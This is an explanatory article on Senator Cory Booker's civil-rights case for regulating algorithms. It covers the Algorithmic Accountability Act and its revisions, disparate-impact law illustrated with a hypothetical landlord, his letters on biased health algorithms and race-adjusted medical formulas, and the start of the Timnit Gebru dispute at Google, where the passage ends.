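# Senator Cory Booker on algorithmic accountability, AI bias and civil rights

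## Booker's career and his civil-rights case for regulating algorithms

Cory Booker is a lawyer and Democrat who has represented New Jersey in the US Senate since October 2013. Since at least 2019 he has treated automated decision systems (software that makes decisions about people or helps humans make them) as a civil-rights matter. He argues that such software can shut people out of homes, jobs and loans along racial lines without anyone intending it, and that the companies using it should have to check for this. He has made this case in letters to companies and federal agencies and in several bills. The main one, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would require large companies to study their systems for bias, but Congress has not passed it.

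### From Newark to the Senate

Booker grew up in Harrington Park, a New Jersey suburb. His parents were among the first Black executives at IBM. After studying at Stanford, Oxford and Yale Law School, he won a seat on Newark's city council in 1998. He lost the 2002 race for mayor, won in 2006 and served until he entered the Senate.

As mayor, Booker was close to the technology industry. He met Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, at a conference dinner in July 2010, and that September Zuckerberg announced a $100 million gift to Newark's schools. In 2012 Booker co-founded a video-sharing company called Waywire. According to the Daily Herald's *Cory Booker's tech startup failed but industry ties lasted* (2019), he helped it raise $1.75 million from backers who included Oprah Winfrey, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and an investment firm of Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman. Booker's first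 Senate disclosure form, in 2013, omitted his ownership stake. An amended form two months later valued it at between $1 million and $5 million, and Booker called the omission inadvertent. Shortly before that year's general election, he announced that he had given the stake to charity. Another video company bought Waywire in 2013, and it no longer operates.

His tone toward the industry then grew much more critical. In 2012 he had called Zuckerberg "an American hero". In 2018, by his own office's account, he got Zuckerberg to commit to a civil-rights audit of Facebook, and by April 2019 he was writing that tech platforms were becoming "engines for discrimination". He still had ties to the industry. His Senate campaigns and political action committee received more than $447,000 from the internet industry from 2013 through 2018, according to a Center for Responsive Politics figure cited by the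 Daily Herald. Schmidt and Hoffman each gave the legal maximum to his presidential campaign. In May 2019 he declined to endorse Senator Elizabeth Warren's call to break up Facebook, but asked for tougher antitrust enforcement.

Booker's presidential campaign ran from February 1, 2019 to January 13, 2020. About ten weeks into it, he introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act with Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York. He also sent his main letters of 2019 on biased software during the campaign. The timing suited a candidate, but he also put his name to new versions of the bill in 2022, 2023 and 2025, when he was not running for president.

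Booker sat on the Senate Commerce Committee in the Congress that opened in January 2017, as his office announced in *Booker Announces Committee Assignments for 115th Congress*. For 2025 and 2026, the New Jersey Globe listed him on Foreign Relations, Judiciary, Agriculture and Small Business, but not Commerce, in *Here's what committees every N.J. member will serve on*. The Senate sent both of the main algorithm bills he backed in 2025 to Commerce, so he had no committee vote on either. He was, however, the top Democrat on the Judiciary subcommittee for antitrust and consumer rights, as his office announced in *Booker to Serve as Top Democrat on Three Senate Subcommittees*.

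Hurley (2026) reported in *Cory Booker wins reelection in New Jersey Senate race* that the Associated Press called the race for Booker on November 3, 2026. The conservative commentator Matt Rooney put the preliminary margin over the Republican, Justin Murphy, at about 27.3 points. In *NJ Republicans Punted on the Booker Race—and Paid a Price*, Rooney (2026) blamed his own side for leaving the top of the ticket almost unfunded, so the result is weak evidence of voters' views on technology policy.

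### From steering to software

Booker gave the shortest version of his argument in a joint press release on April 10, 2019, issued by Sen. Ron Wyden's office as *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019). He began by saying that fifty years earlier his parents had run into "real estate steering" in New Jersey, in which agents kept Black couples away from certain neighborhoods. They prevailed with help from local advocates and "the backing of federal legislation", presumably the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

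A couple whom an agent steers away from a street has at least met the agent. Booker said that in 2019 the same discrimination could take the form of "houses that you never know are for sale", or of jobs and loans that a person never hears about. Someone who never saw an offer has no reason to complain or call a lawyer. Because the people harmed can't find the bias, Booker argued, companies must look for it by regularly evaluating their tools for accuracy, fairness, bias and discrimination.

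In that statement, Booker goes from the family story to the remedy without explaining why software would discriminate when nobody has told it to. He explained this six months later, in an October 2019 letter to Ben Carson, then head of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the federal agency that enforces the Fair Housing Act. Algorithmic bias, he wrote in the letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, comes from "incomplete data sets and historic human biases" and rarely from a single protected characteristic (a trait such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination) or an obvious substitute for one.

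A model can learn bias through ordinary statistics. A developer trains it on past cases and their outcomes, and the model fits whatever pattern connects the two. A New York Times opinion piece, *The Legislation That Targets the Racist Impacts of Tech*, used medical-school admissions as its example. If admissions officers spent decades turning away women and people of color, a model trained on those records to pick future students will tend to rate such applicants low. Deleting the column for race doesn't fix this, because other columns (address, surname, schooling) together carry much of the same information.

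Booker's best evidence was Facebook. In March 2019 HUD charged the company with violating the Fair Housing Act by letting advertisers discriminate on grounds that included race, religion and disability. Facebook removed the suspect categories from its advertisers' options, but Booker's letter cited new research indicating that its ad-delivery system was also partly responsible for bias in who saw housing ads. The case supported nearly all of his argument, including his point that victims don't come forward, since researchers rather than excluded renters found this second problem. When the bill came out, Booker again addressed intent. He said that HUD's action was an important step but that lawmakers had to dig into the "pernicious ways" discrimination works on platforms, sometimes unintentionally, according to O'Brien's Associated Press report, *Democrats want feds to target the 'black box'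 of AI bias*.

### Disparate impact, with numbers

American law already has a concept for discrimination without intent, called disparate impact. It applies when a rule or system burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification.

Suppose a large landlord screens tenants with a scoring program. In a year, 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply, and the program approves 600 of the white applicants and 360 of the Black applicants. A Black applicant is therefore 60% as likely as a white applicant to be approved. The program uses credit scores, past addresses and court records of eviction filings, including filings that a judge later threw out, but it has no field for race.

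The gap alone does not make the landlord liable. Under the rule HUD adopted in 2013, a court or the agency works through three steps. The applicants must first show that the scoring program causes the gap. The landlord can then try to prove that the program serves a legitimate need, such as predicting who will miss rent. If the landlord succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would serve that need. For example, if a version without the dismissed eviction filings predicted missed rent just as well and approved 580 white and 480 Black applicants, the applicants would have a strong case. If every alternative version predicted much worse, the original gap may well be lawful.

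In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld this kind of claim under the Fair Housing Act. The AI Now Institute (2019), a research group that studies the social effects of AI, told HUD that the 2013 rule was consistent with that ruling. Employment law has a similar doctrine under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. So a judge could already rule against the landlord's program without a statute about algorithms.

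Someone has to bring the case, which is difficult because each of the 640 rejected Black applicants sees only their own rejection. Computing the 60% and 36% figures requires the records of both groups. Mortgage lenders have to report applicants' race to the federal government, so outsiders can make roughly this comparison for home loans, but no similar federal reporting exists for tenant screening or ad delivery.

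Booker's 2019 letter defended the doctrine against a HUD proposal that would have weakened it for these systems. HUD said the proposal would bring its rule into line with *Inclusive Communities*. Under it, a landlord could defeat a claim by showing that none of the program's inputs was a protected characteristic or a substitute for one. The landlord in the example could use this defense, since no single input stands in for race, and the gap between 60% and 36% would remain. Another defense covered landlords who used a third party's model. Booker objected that no one would then answer for a biased algorithm, and that landlords would have a reason to avoid asking their vendors questions. His first objection is a little strong, since HUD's idea was that plaintiffs could sue the model's maker. The second seems right, because a landlord excused for a vendor's errors gains nothing by finding them.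 HUD finished a revised rule in 2020, a federal court blocked it before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023.

### What a duty to test would add

Booker's argument implies that Congress should require companies to test their software for discrimination even if such discrimination is already illegal, because the prohibition works only after someone has found the harm, and testing is how someone finds it. In the landlord's case, testing would reveal the gap and also the better version of the program, which no rejected applicant could have discovered from outside. Testing also catches failures that no discrimination law covers, such as a program that is wrong about everybody.

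There are real objections to such testing. Landlords and many lenders don't record applicants' race, so they would have to estimate it from names and addresses, which would introduce errors. A company that tests its own product has an interest in getting a reassuring result, and in not recording a bad one that a plaintiff might later obtain. Booker's letter to HUD called for third-party audits, which would help with this. A test also needs a baseline. If the landlord's human managers used to approve 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black ones, the program's 36% is an improvement, even if it still looks unfair. In his 2019 statements, Booker said that software can repeat old discrimination, but not how often it does so or whether it does worse than the people it replaces. That uncertainty is some reason to test, because nobody can answer those questions without the numbers.

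All of this depended on a government willing to act on what a test revealed. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In January 2026 HUD proposed deleting its 2013 rule altogether. Williams (2026), in *HUD Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Regulations in New Proposal*, pointed out that, unlike in 2019, HUD offered no replacement and wanted the courts to work out how to judge disparate-impact claims.

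HUD's stated reason, as quoted in Homes for the Homeless' *HUD Moves to Eliminate Disparate Impact Rule*, was that the rule presumed unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes varied between groups. That describes the three steps poorly, because the landlord with a 24-point gap can still win under them. A better objection is that a cautious company will adjust its numbers to avoid a lawsuit it would probably have won. The National Fair Housing Alliance, in its *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), urged the agency not to go ahead, as did other civil-rights and housing groups. Booker signed a Senate letter that also opposed the change. According to the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the signers warned that it would embolden covert discrimination, including through property technology that runs on AI.

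Deleting the rule would leave the Fair Housing Act and *Inclusive Communities* in place, and private plaintiffs could still sue, but with less help. That help was already shrinking. Booker himself led another letter, in which he and 31 other senators objected to new HUD funding terms for the nonprofit groups that investigate housing complaints. His office's release, *Booker, Warnock, Van Hollen, Colleagues Demand HUD Reverse Changes*, put those groups' share of the country's housing-discrimination complaints at more than 74%.

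The retreat makes a duty to test more useful as a source of evidence, because with fewer officials looking for hidden gaps, a company's own test may be the only place where one shows up. It also makes the duty a weaker deterrent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that would enforce the Algorithmic Accountability Act, is part of the same federal government, and a company that finds a 24-point gap has less to fear if no agency will pursue it. A duty to test was a sensible supplement to civil-rights law in 2019, but on its own it is now a weaker substitute for that law, which is some reason to want new prohibitions as well. Booker has cosponsored a bill of that kind, the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts led. Government Executive's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* (2025) described it as protecting people's civil rights when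 algorithms process their data for major life decisions.

### How his wording has changed

In 2019 Booker spoke about houses, his family and things people never see. In a release at the end of that year, *Booker, Colleagues Demand HUD Review Facial Recognition Technology Use in Public Housing*, his office described his aim as making sure that existing bias "does not become augmented and automated".

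By September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Booker's wording had changed. In *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), again from Wyden's office, he spoke of "AI systems" where he had earlier said "algorithms". He no longer mentioned his parents and instead listed known failures: hospital software that understated Black patients' needs, hiring tools that discriminated against women and minority candidates, and facial recognition that made more errors on darker skin. He said the bill would "hold bad actors accountable" and help create "a safer AI future".

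The list made Booker's case easier to prove but also changed it slightly. His concern in 2019 was that nobody could see the discrimination, but by 2023 it was that there were already too many examples of it. "Bad actors" also fits awkwardly with his earlier and better point that a company can discriminate without meaning to. "Safer" sounds like the language of people who worry about losing control of very powerful AI, but every example he gave was about bias.

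In 2025 and 2026, Booker expressed his position mostly by joining measures that other senators led. He was one of seven senators who joined Wyden on the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) in June, and one of four who joined Markey on the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) that December. The 2026 letter on HUD's rule returned to housing, where he had started, but by then the senators were defending the older law he had used as a standard for judging the new software.

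## What the Algorithmic Accountability Act would require, and how it has changed

Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke lead the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and Booker cosponsors it. In 2019 he was Wyden's only cosponsor. When he introduced that version on the Senate floor, Wyden (2019) described what "Senator Booker and I" intended to change and thanked Booker for his efforts. *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), a release from Clarke's office, credited all three with the next version. A later release from Clarke's office (2025) named only Wyden as the leader in the Senate. The texts don't show who drafted which provision, so the record supports calling Booker an early and steady backer but not the author.

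Members of Congress have introduced four versions of the bill, and Congress has not voted on any of them. The 2019 Senate bill died in committee, according to *US SB1108* (2019), a page on the bill-tracking site LegiScan. ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) lists 31 cosponsors for the House companion, all Democrats, and the later versions have had no Republican support either. The counts below leave out the lead sponsors.

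| Version | Senate cosponsors | House cosponsors | Last recorded step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (S. 1108, H.R. 2231) | 1 Democrat (Booker) | 31 Democrats | Senate committee, April 10, 2019; House subcommittee, April 11, 2019 | LegiScan, ProPublica |
| 2022 (S. 3572, H.R. 6580) | 9 Democrats | 39 Democrats | Senate committee, February 3, 2022; House subcommittee, February 4, 2022 | LegiScan, LegiScan |
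| 2023 (S. 2892, H.R. 5628) | 11 Democrats | 13 Democrats at introduction | Senate committee, September 21, 2023; House introduction, same day | LegiScan, U.S. Congress |
| 2025 (S. 2164, H.R. 5511) | 7 Democrats | 30 Democrats | Senate committee, June 25, 2025; House committee, September 19, 2025 | LegiScan, LegiScan |

The 2025 bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass one first.

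### The 2019 version

Under the 2019 bill, the FTC would have written rules requiring companies to study their "high-risk" automated decision systems. The rules would have applied to companies with more than $50 million in yearly revenue or data on at least 1 million people or devices, and to data brokers, which collect and sell information about people who aren't their customers.

The definition of high risk was loose. In *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Joshua New explained that a system qualified if it threatened privacy or might produce biased decisions. It could also qualify just for using data on something like religion or gender identity.

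For each such system, the company would have had to examine how the design and training data affected accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security, and then correct any problems it found. It would also have had to review how well its information systems protected personal data. The company could have kept the results private. The FTC and state attorneys general could have sued violators, but they would not have routinely received the assessments. Booker argued that people can't see this kind of discrimination, but the 2019 bill would still have left it hidden from most of them.

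The bill also could not go beyond the FTC's authority. Wyden told the Senate that algorithms could determine whether Americans were hired, got a mortgage or were "sent to jail", but the FTC has no power over courts. The FTC Act also excludes banks, so the bill would have covered a mortgage company's software but not a bank's. In *Algorithmic Accountability Act Reflects Growing Interest in Regulation of AI*, the law firm Crowell & Moring questioned whether the bill could apply directly to insurers, because of an older federal statute on insurance regulation. The 2025 bill relies on the same FTC authority, so these limits remain.

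### The 2022 rewrite and its successors

The 2022 version replaced high-risk systems with the narrower concept of a critical decision. A critical decision has a legal, material or similarly significant effect on someone's access to things such as housing, work, credit, health care and education, or on their cost or terms. A company would have to assess a system that feeds into such a decision, regardless of what data the system holds.

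Companies would also have to send the FTC summaries of their assessments. The FTC would publish a yearly overview and run a searchable public database of the systems. It would get a Bureau of Technology with at least 50 staff for this work and could hire 25 more people for enforcement. The rewrite also extended the duty to fairly small vendors that sell decision software to large companies and dropped the separate category for data brokers.

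The Senate texts of 2023 and 2025 repeat the 2022 text almost word for word. In 2023, Sen. Ron Wyden's office announced that the bill applied to new generative AI systems, which produce text or images on request, and the office's summary, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), also named generative AI. The bill itself, U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), doesn't use the term, but its definition covers such systems because it includes any software whose output "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". A chatbot would count if a leasing agent pasted an application into it and followed its advice.

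The 2025 House bill may be slightly narrower than the Senate bill. Its official title refers to "certain algorithms", and Congress Docket's automated summary, *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, indicates that the bill covers machine learning, AI and similar techniques. If so, a simple points system written by hand could fall under the Senate bill but not the House one.

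### A landlord under the 2025 bill

The landlord from the earlier example, which we will call Larkfield, uses a scoring program that approved 60% of white applicants and 36% of Black ones. Larkfield takes in $80 million a year and buys the program from a vendor that takes in $6 million a year.

The U.S. Senate version, S. 2164, would cover Larkfield because the company uses software to make a critical decision and has averaged more than $50 million in yearly receipts over three years. Larkfield would also qualify if it were worth more than $250 million, or if it used identifying information on more than 1 million people, households or devices for such software. The vendor would have to comply too, because it has more than $5 million in yearly receipts and sells to a company of Larkfield's size. Since the vendor might not know it sells to such a company, Larkfield would have to tell it.

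The FTC would have two years to write regulations, which would take effect two years later. If the bill became law in January 2027, Larkfield might have no duties under it until January 2031.

After that, Larkfield would have to assess any new program before using it and keep assessing it afterward. It would start with the process the program replaces. If its managers used to approve only 30% of Black applicants, Larkfield should document that as the baseline. It would then measure the program's performance, including differences by race, sex, disability and other traits it has information on. It would also record where its credit scores and eviction filings came from, why it used them and what alternatives it explored. This last step could do a lot of good, because someone at Larkfield would have a reason to try the fairer version, which leaves out dismissed eviction filings.

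If Larkfield found a likely serious harm, it would have to "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" it. For any harm it left in place, it would have to document the compelling, nondiscriminatory interest that justified doing so and explain why nothing else would serve that interest. Courts apply a similar test in disparate-impact cases, but Larkfield would apply this one to its own decisions.

Larkfield would send the FTC a summary before it started using the program and another every year. The summary should include the differences between groups and what Larkfield did about them. The full assessment would stay with Larkfield, which would have to keep it for three years after retiring the program. A tenant's lawyer could presumably demand it in a discrimination lawsuit.

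The public would see much less. The FTC's database would list Larkfield's name, the kind of decision, the data sources, the type of metrics it uses and a link to any appeals process. A rejected applicant could find out that Larkfield scores people partly on eviction filings, but not its approval rates by race, which she would need most.

If Larkfield skipped the assessment or the report, the FTC could treat this as a violation of its rules against unfair or deceptive practices. The penalties would be those in the FTC Act, which in 2025 could exceed $50,000 per violation. A state attorney general could also sue Larkfield in federal court on behalf of residents, normally after notifying the FTC. The bill gives rejected applicants no right to sue.

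State enforcement is useful if the FTC loses interest, but it depends on the FTC having written regulations. Larkfield breaks the law by violating those regulations, so without them the attorneys general have nothing to enforce under the bill. They would still have their own states' laws, because the bill's final clause leaves all state, tribal and local law in force.

### How a biased tool could pass

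Larkfield could comply with all of this and keep its program unchanged, most simply by never learning the 36% figure. The bill lets companies that don't record race estimate it from substitutes such as ZIP codes, but it also accepts the excuse that demographic data is "too sensitive to collect, infer, or store". Larkfield would have to report this excuse to the FTC, which could challenge it.

Suppose Larkfield does estimate race. The bill requires it to look for "differential performance" but lets Larkfield define successful performance. Larkfield might honestly choose to measure the share of accepted tenants who pay their rent on time, since a landlord cares about missed rent. If 95% of the white tenants and 95% of the Black tenants do, the program performs equally well for both groups by that measure, and the gap in approvals doesn't show up.

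The list of traits to test includes race, socioeconomic status and veteran status but omits national origin and ethnicity, although the Fair Housing Act protects national origin. The sponsors' 2023 summary cited a lawsuit over a tenant-screening system that allegedly turned away Black and Hispanic renters disproportionately. As the bill is written, a company could test for bias against Black renters but not Hispanic renters unless the FTC added the missing traits.

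Even a company that measures the right thing only has to attempt a fix. The section on consumers' rights is similarly weak. Larkfield would have to evaluate whether it notifies applicants about the program and lets them opt out or appeal, but it could answer that it does none of these things.

Smaller companies could be exempt from the process. A landlord with $30 million in receipts, $100 million in equity and files on 200,000 people would have no obligations to the FTC under the bill, assuming no larger company controlled it. The same would be true of a small vendor that sold only to landlords like that, even if those landlords housed much of a city's population.

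The FTC could close several of these gaps in its regulations, for example by requiring landlords to compare approval rates, but it could also leave them open. The bill's effect would therefore depend heavily on who runs the FTC during the two years after enactment. Supporters such as EPIC (2025), a privacy research group that has endorsed the bill since 2019, have accepted that risk.

### The Center for Data Innovation's objections

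In 2019, New mainly objected that the bill held software to a stricter standard than people. He argued that if a decision can seriously harm someone, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a program makes it.

The later drafts address only part of this. Because Larkfield must study the process it is replacing, its assessment could show that the program approves more Black applicants than the managers did. But if Larkfield had kept its managers, it would not have had to do an assessment. A company that wants to avoid the paperwork therefore has a reason to keep the more biased method. At Larkfield, that would mean approving 60 fewer Black applicants in every 1,000 than the program would have.

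The best reply is that software is much easier to test. Larkfield can run the same 2,000 applications through two versions of a program in an afternoon, and it can't do that with a manager. A flaw in a widely sold program also recurs in every building that uses the program. These are good reasons to start with software, but they don't show that human decisions need no scrutiny.

New also thought the bill fit poorly with how programmers work, because they update software constantly and can't carry out a new assessment after every small change. The later texts partly address this. They define an assessment as an ongoing study, require yearly summaries and direct the FTC to consider that some tests are possible only at certain stages. They don't specify how much a program must change before it counts as new, which matters because a new program needs a report before anyone uses it.

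His objection to exempting small firms still mostly applies. The rewrite extended the bill to vendors with more than $5 million in receipts and let smaller companies report voluntarily, but the tenants of small landlords could still be unprotected. A family that rents out ten apartments, though, can hardly produce an assessment designed for a corporation. Putting more of the duty on vendors seems the better solution, and the bill could go further by covering vendors whose customers are all small.

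The rewrite did better on two other points. New had complained that the bill could cover a clothing store just for analyzing its customers by gender, and the focus on critical decisions fixes that. He had also wanted companies to publish their assessments with trade secrets removed. The FTC's database would make a little of that information public, but not the results.

None of the later drafts adopted his main alternative, voluntary assessments with rewards for companies that did them. If the FTC then found harm, a company that had done an assessment would be presumed not to have intended it and would get perhaps 30 or 60 days to fix its system. This would ease companies' fear of recording bias they could be sued over. But a landlord that already suspected a large gap could decline to take part, even though its applicants most need the test.

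### The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act

In 2023 Wyden's office recommended the Algorithmic Accountability Act partly because it would not "open broad new categories of liability". Markey's Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (S. 3308), which Booker cosponsors, would create new liability. It would forbid companies to sell or use algorithms that discriminate, including by disparate impact, in housing, work, credit and many other areas. Clarke leads the House companion, whose text appears in AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025).

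Under this bill, a court would judge Larkfield's 24-point gap by nearly the same test as in HUD's 2013 rule, but the test would be in a statute, so HUD couldn't remove it. The bill doesn't specify who must prove that a better alternative exists, a burden that HUD's rule placed on the applicants. It does help applicants by presuming that a court may judge the program as a whole, so they wouldn't have to work out which input caused the gap.

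The bill also provides for outside audits. Before selling the program, the vendor would have to decide whether it could plausibly cause harm. If so, the vendor would have to hire an independent auditor with no financial interest in the company beyond the audit fee. If not, the vendor would file an explanation with the FTC. The weak point is that the company decides whether it needs an audit it would have to pay for. The provision is still much firmer than the one in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which mentions independent auditing only as one possible way to consult people.

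Rejected applicants could appeal to a human and sue without waiting for the FTC or an attorney general to act. The list of protected characteristics includes ethnicity, national origin and source of income, which fills the gap for Hispanic renters and could help people who pay with housing vouchers. The bill also covers companies that sell algorithms to governments for bail and sentencing decisions, so it is closer to Wyden's 2019 remark about jail than his own bill is.

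All this would cost companies more. The ban applies to anyone who uses a covered algorithm commercially, so the family with ten apartments would have to comply too. The threat of private lawsuits could also lead a cautious landlord to abandon a useful program. If Congress passed both bills, large companies would have to complete two overlapping sets of assessments. Congress has not advanced either bill so far. The last action on the Markey bill and its House companion came on December 2, 2025, when both went to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB6356* (2025).

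## Booker's letters and bills on health algorithms, Google, advertising and facial recognition

Booker sent several letters about biased software while his bills stalled. On December 3, 2019, he and Senator Ron Wyden wrote to the FTC and to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programs. They also wrote to UnitedHealth, Humana, Cigna, Aetna and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association. The senators were responding to a new study in *Science*, according to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Wyden's office.

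### The study behind the 2019 letters

That study, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), is some of the best evidence for Booker's general argument because the researchers had the program's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records. Outsiders who suspect a commercial program of bias can usually see only its results.

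Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. An algorithm from Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, gave each patient a risk score, which the hospital used to choose people for a program offering extra nursing and appointments. The hospital automatically put forward anyone scoring above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

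The program did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's costs for the next year, on the reasonable theory that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggested several causes, including poverty, mistrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices.

Suppose a white patient with four chronic illnesses costs $10,000 a year and a Black patient with the same four costs $8,200. A program that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the Black patient lower, and that patient might need a fifth illness to rank as high. The real data showed a similar gap. At the 97th percentile of the ranking, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

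The program was close to fair when judged by cost. Among the riskiest 5% of patients, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. Shulas (2019) reported in *U.S. Senators Target UnitedHealth, Humana, Aetna, Cigna, BCBSA with Algorithm Bias Inquiry* that a UnitedHealth spokesperson defended the program as "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but designing it to predict cost was also the problem. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would allow a company to define success as predicting cost, and a company that did so could have tested this program by race and truthfully reported almost no gap.

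The study's best-known result is that fixing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues got this figure from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Retraining the software had a smaller effect, with the top group 14.1% Black when it predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. The researchers also worked with the program's maker on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, and by their measure it cut the bias by 84%.

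Industry experts told Fierce Healthcare, for *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias*, that the harm from such a program depends heavily on how doctors use it. In the study, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, so the doctors' judgment had corrected very little.

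### The questions and what came of them

The senators asked the insurers what decisions their algorithms made, how many people they affected, how often anyone audited them for bias, and whether the companies compared results before and after introducing an algorithm. They also asked the insurers to stop using biased algorithms, where possible, until the companies had fixed them. The letter to Aetna set a deadline of December 31, 2019, according to Eddy's *Senators urge health orgs to combat racial bias in AI algorithms*.

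These questions might not have caught the Optum problem, because an insurer that checked its program's predictions against cost could have answered nearly all of them reassuringly. The request for details of each algorithm's methodology came closest, since a full answer would have revealed that the program was predicting medical costs.

The senators asked CMS whether it required hospitals and health plans to submit data on their algorithms. They asked the FTC to commit to an investigation. Nextgov's *Senators Want to Know How FTC, CMS Will Prevent Bias* reported that they also asked both agencies whether their existing enforcement powers were sufficient.

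Neither senator appears to have published any replies, and a letter from individual senators does not legally require one. A Senate committee can issue a subpoena, but Republicans controlled the committees in 2019. The FTC can order companies to hand over information, but to study the insurance business it first needs a request from a majority of the Senate or House commerce committee. It could probably have examined Optum as a seller of software without such a request.

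Some of the response began before the senators wrote. Optum's work with the researchers appears in the study, and New York's insurance and health regulators had already opened inquiries. In 2020 Obermeyer presented the findings at PrivacyCon, the FTC's research conference, though this did not amount to an FTC investigation. Wyden still cited the study years later, when he chaired a Senate Finance Committee hearing on AI in health care. He complained that "nobody's watching," according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*.

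### Medical formulas that use race

Optum's program was biased although it ignored race. In September 2020 Booker signed a letter about formulas doctors use that, by contrast, deliberately adjust a patient's results for race. The letter went to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency. Elizabeth Warren was listed first, followed by Wyden, Booker and Representative Barbara Lee of California.

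Their main example was the formula for kidney function. According to the letter, published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2020), the formula raised the estimated kidney function of every patient identified as Black. The adjustment came from a 1999 study and was based on the idea that Black patients have more muscle, which affects the blood test. But the formula didn't measure muscle. One kidney specialist found that without the adjustment, nearly a third of Black patients would have moved into a more severe category of disease.

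Another formula gave Black patients a lower risk score for kidney stones, which could discourage doctors from looking for them. A calculator for women who had already had a cesarean section gave Black and Latina patients a lower chance of a successful vaginal birth, which could push them toward more surgery. The calculator's makers had found that marital status and insurance type also predicted the outcome, but they left those out and kept race.

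The lawmakers asked AHRQ seven questions, including how common such formulas were, how sound the science was, and what had happened to patients at hospitals that dropped race. The last question matters because deleting race from a formula can also make it less accurate. Replacing race with the factor it stood in for seems safer. A San Francisco hospital began doing this in 2019 by putting a measure of muscle mass into the kidney formula.

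AHRQ produced such a review in December 2023. The results of the 63 studies it covered were more mixed than the letter might suggest. Some algorithms widened racial gaps, some narrowed them, and others made no clear difference. Doctors and hospitals had also been pressing for change, so it's hard to say how much the letter mattered. The national organ transplant network, which works under a federal contract, banned the race-adjusted kidney formula in 2022 and then made hospitals correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the formula had held back.

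The Department of Health and Human Services went further in 2024 with a rule that barred hospitals and insurers receiving federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients' care. From May 2025, they also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that used traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty would have covered Optum's program because it used age and sex, not because it used cost, which was the source of its racial bias.

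Since then the department has mostly pulled back. In March 2025 it announced that it would merge AHRQ into a new office. In April CMS declined to adopt a proposal that would have required private Medicare plans to make sure their AI tools treated patients equitably. In December the department proposed dropping a requirement that makers of certified health-records software disclose how their predictive tools work, including how they had tested them for fairness.

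### Timnit Gebru and Google

The hospital study was possible because outsiders could examine a company's product. In December 2020, Booker joined a dispute about what happens when a company's critics are its own employees.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team and was known for research showing that facial recognition made more errors on women and people of color. On December 2, 2020, she announced that Google had forced her out after a conflict over a paper she had co-written about large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and generate new text.

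MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) described four concerns in the draft about language models: training them used a lot of energy, their training data was too big for anyone to check for racist or sexist material, the money going into them pulled researchers away from other approaches, and their fluent text could fool people. The third concern looks weaker now, since language models have since driven much of the progress in AI. The second is close to Booker's own argument, because people can't check undocumented data for bias.

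Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper didn't meet the company's standard for publication. He said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Google had received it only a day before its submission to a conference. The draft listed 128 references and mentioned some of that work, but argued that the work wasn't enough. Another Google researcher said the company had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of their literature reviews. This makes Dean's explanation less convincing, though it doesn't prove that Google wanted to suppress the criticism.

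The two sides also disagreed about how Gebru left. Dean said she had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that Google accepted her resignation. VentureBeat reported in *AI ethics pioneer's exit from Google involved research into risks and inequality* that Gebru said she had never offered to resign. She said she had asked to discuss a last day of work after her vacation, but she lost access to her company email before she got back. In both accounts, Gebru had apparently raised the possibility of leaving, and Google decided when and how.

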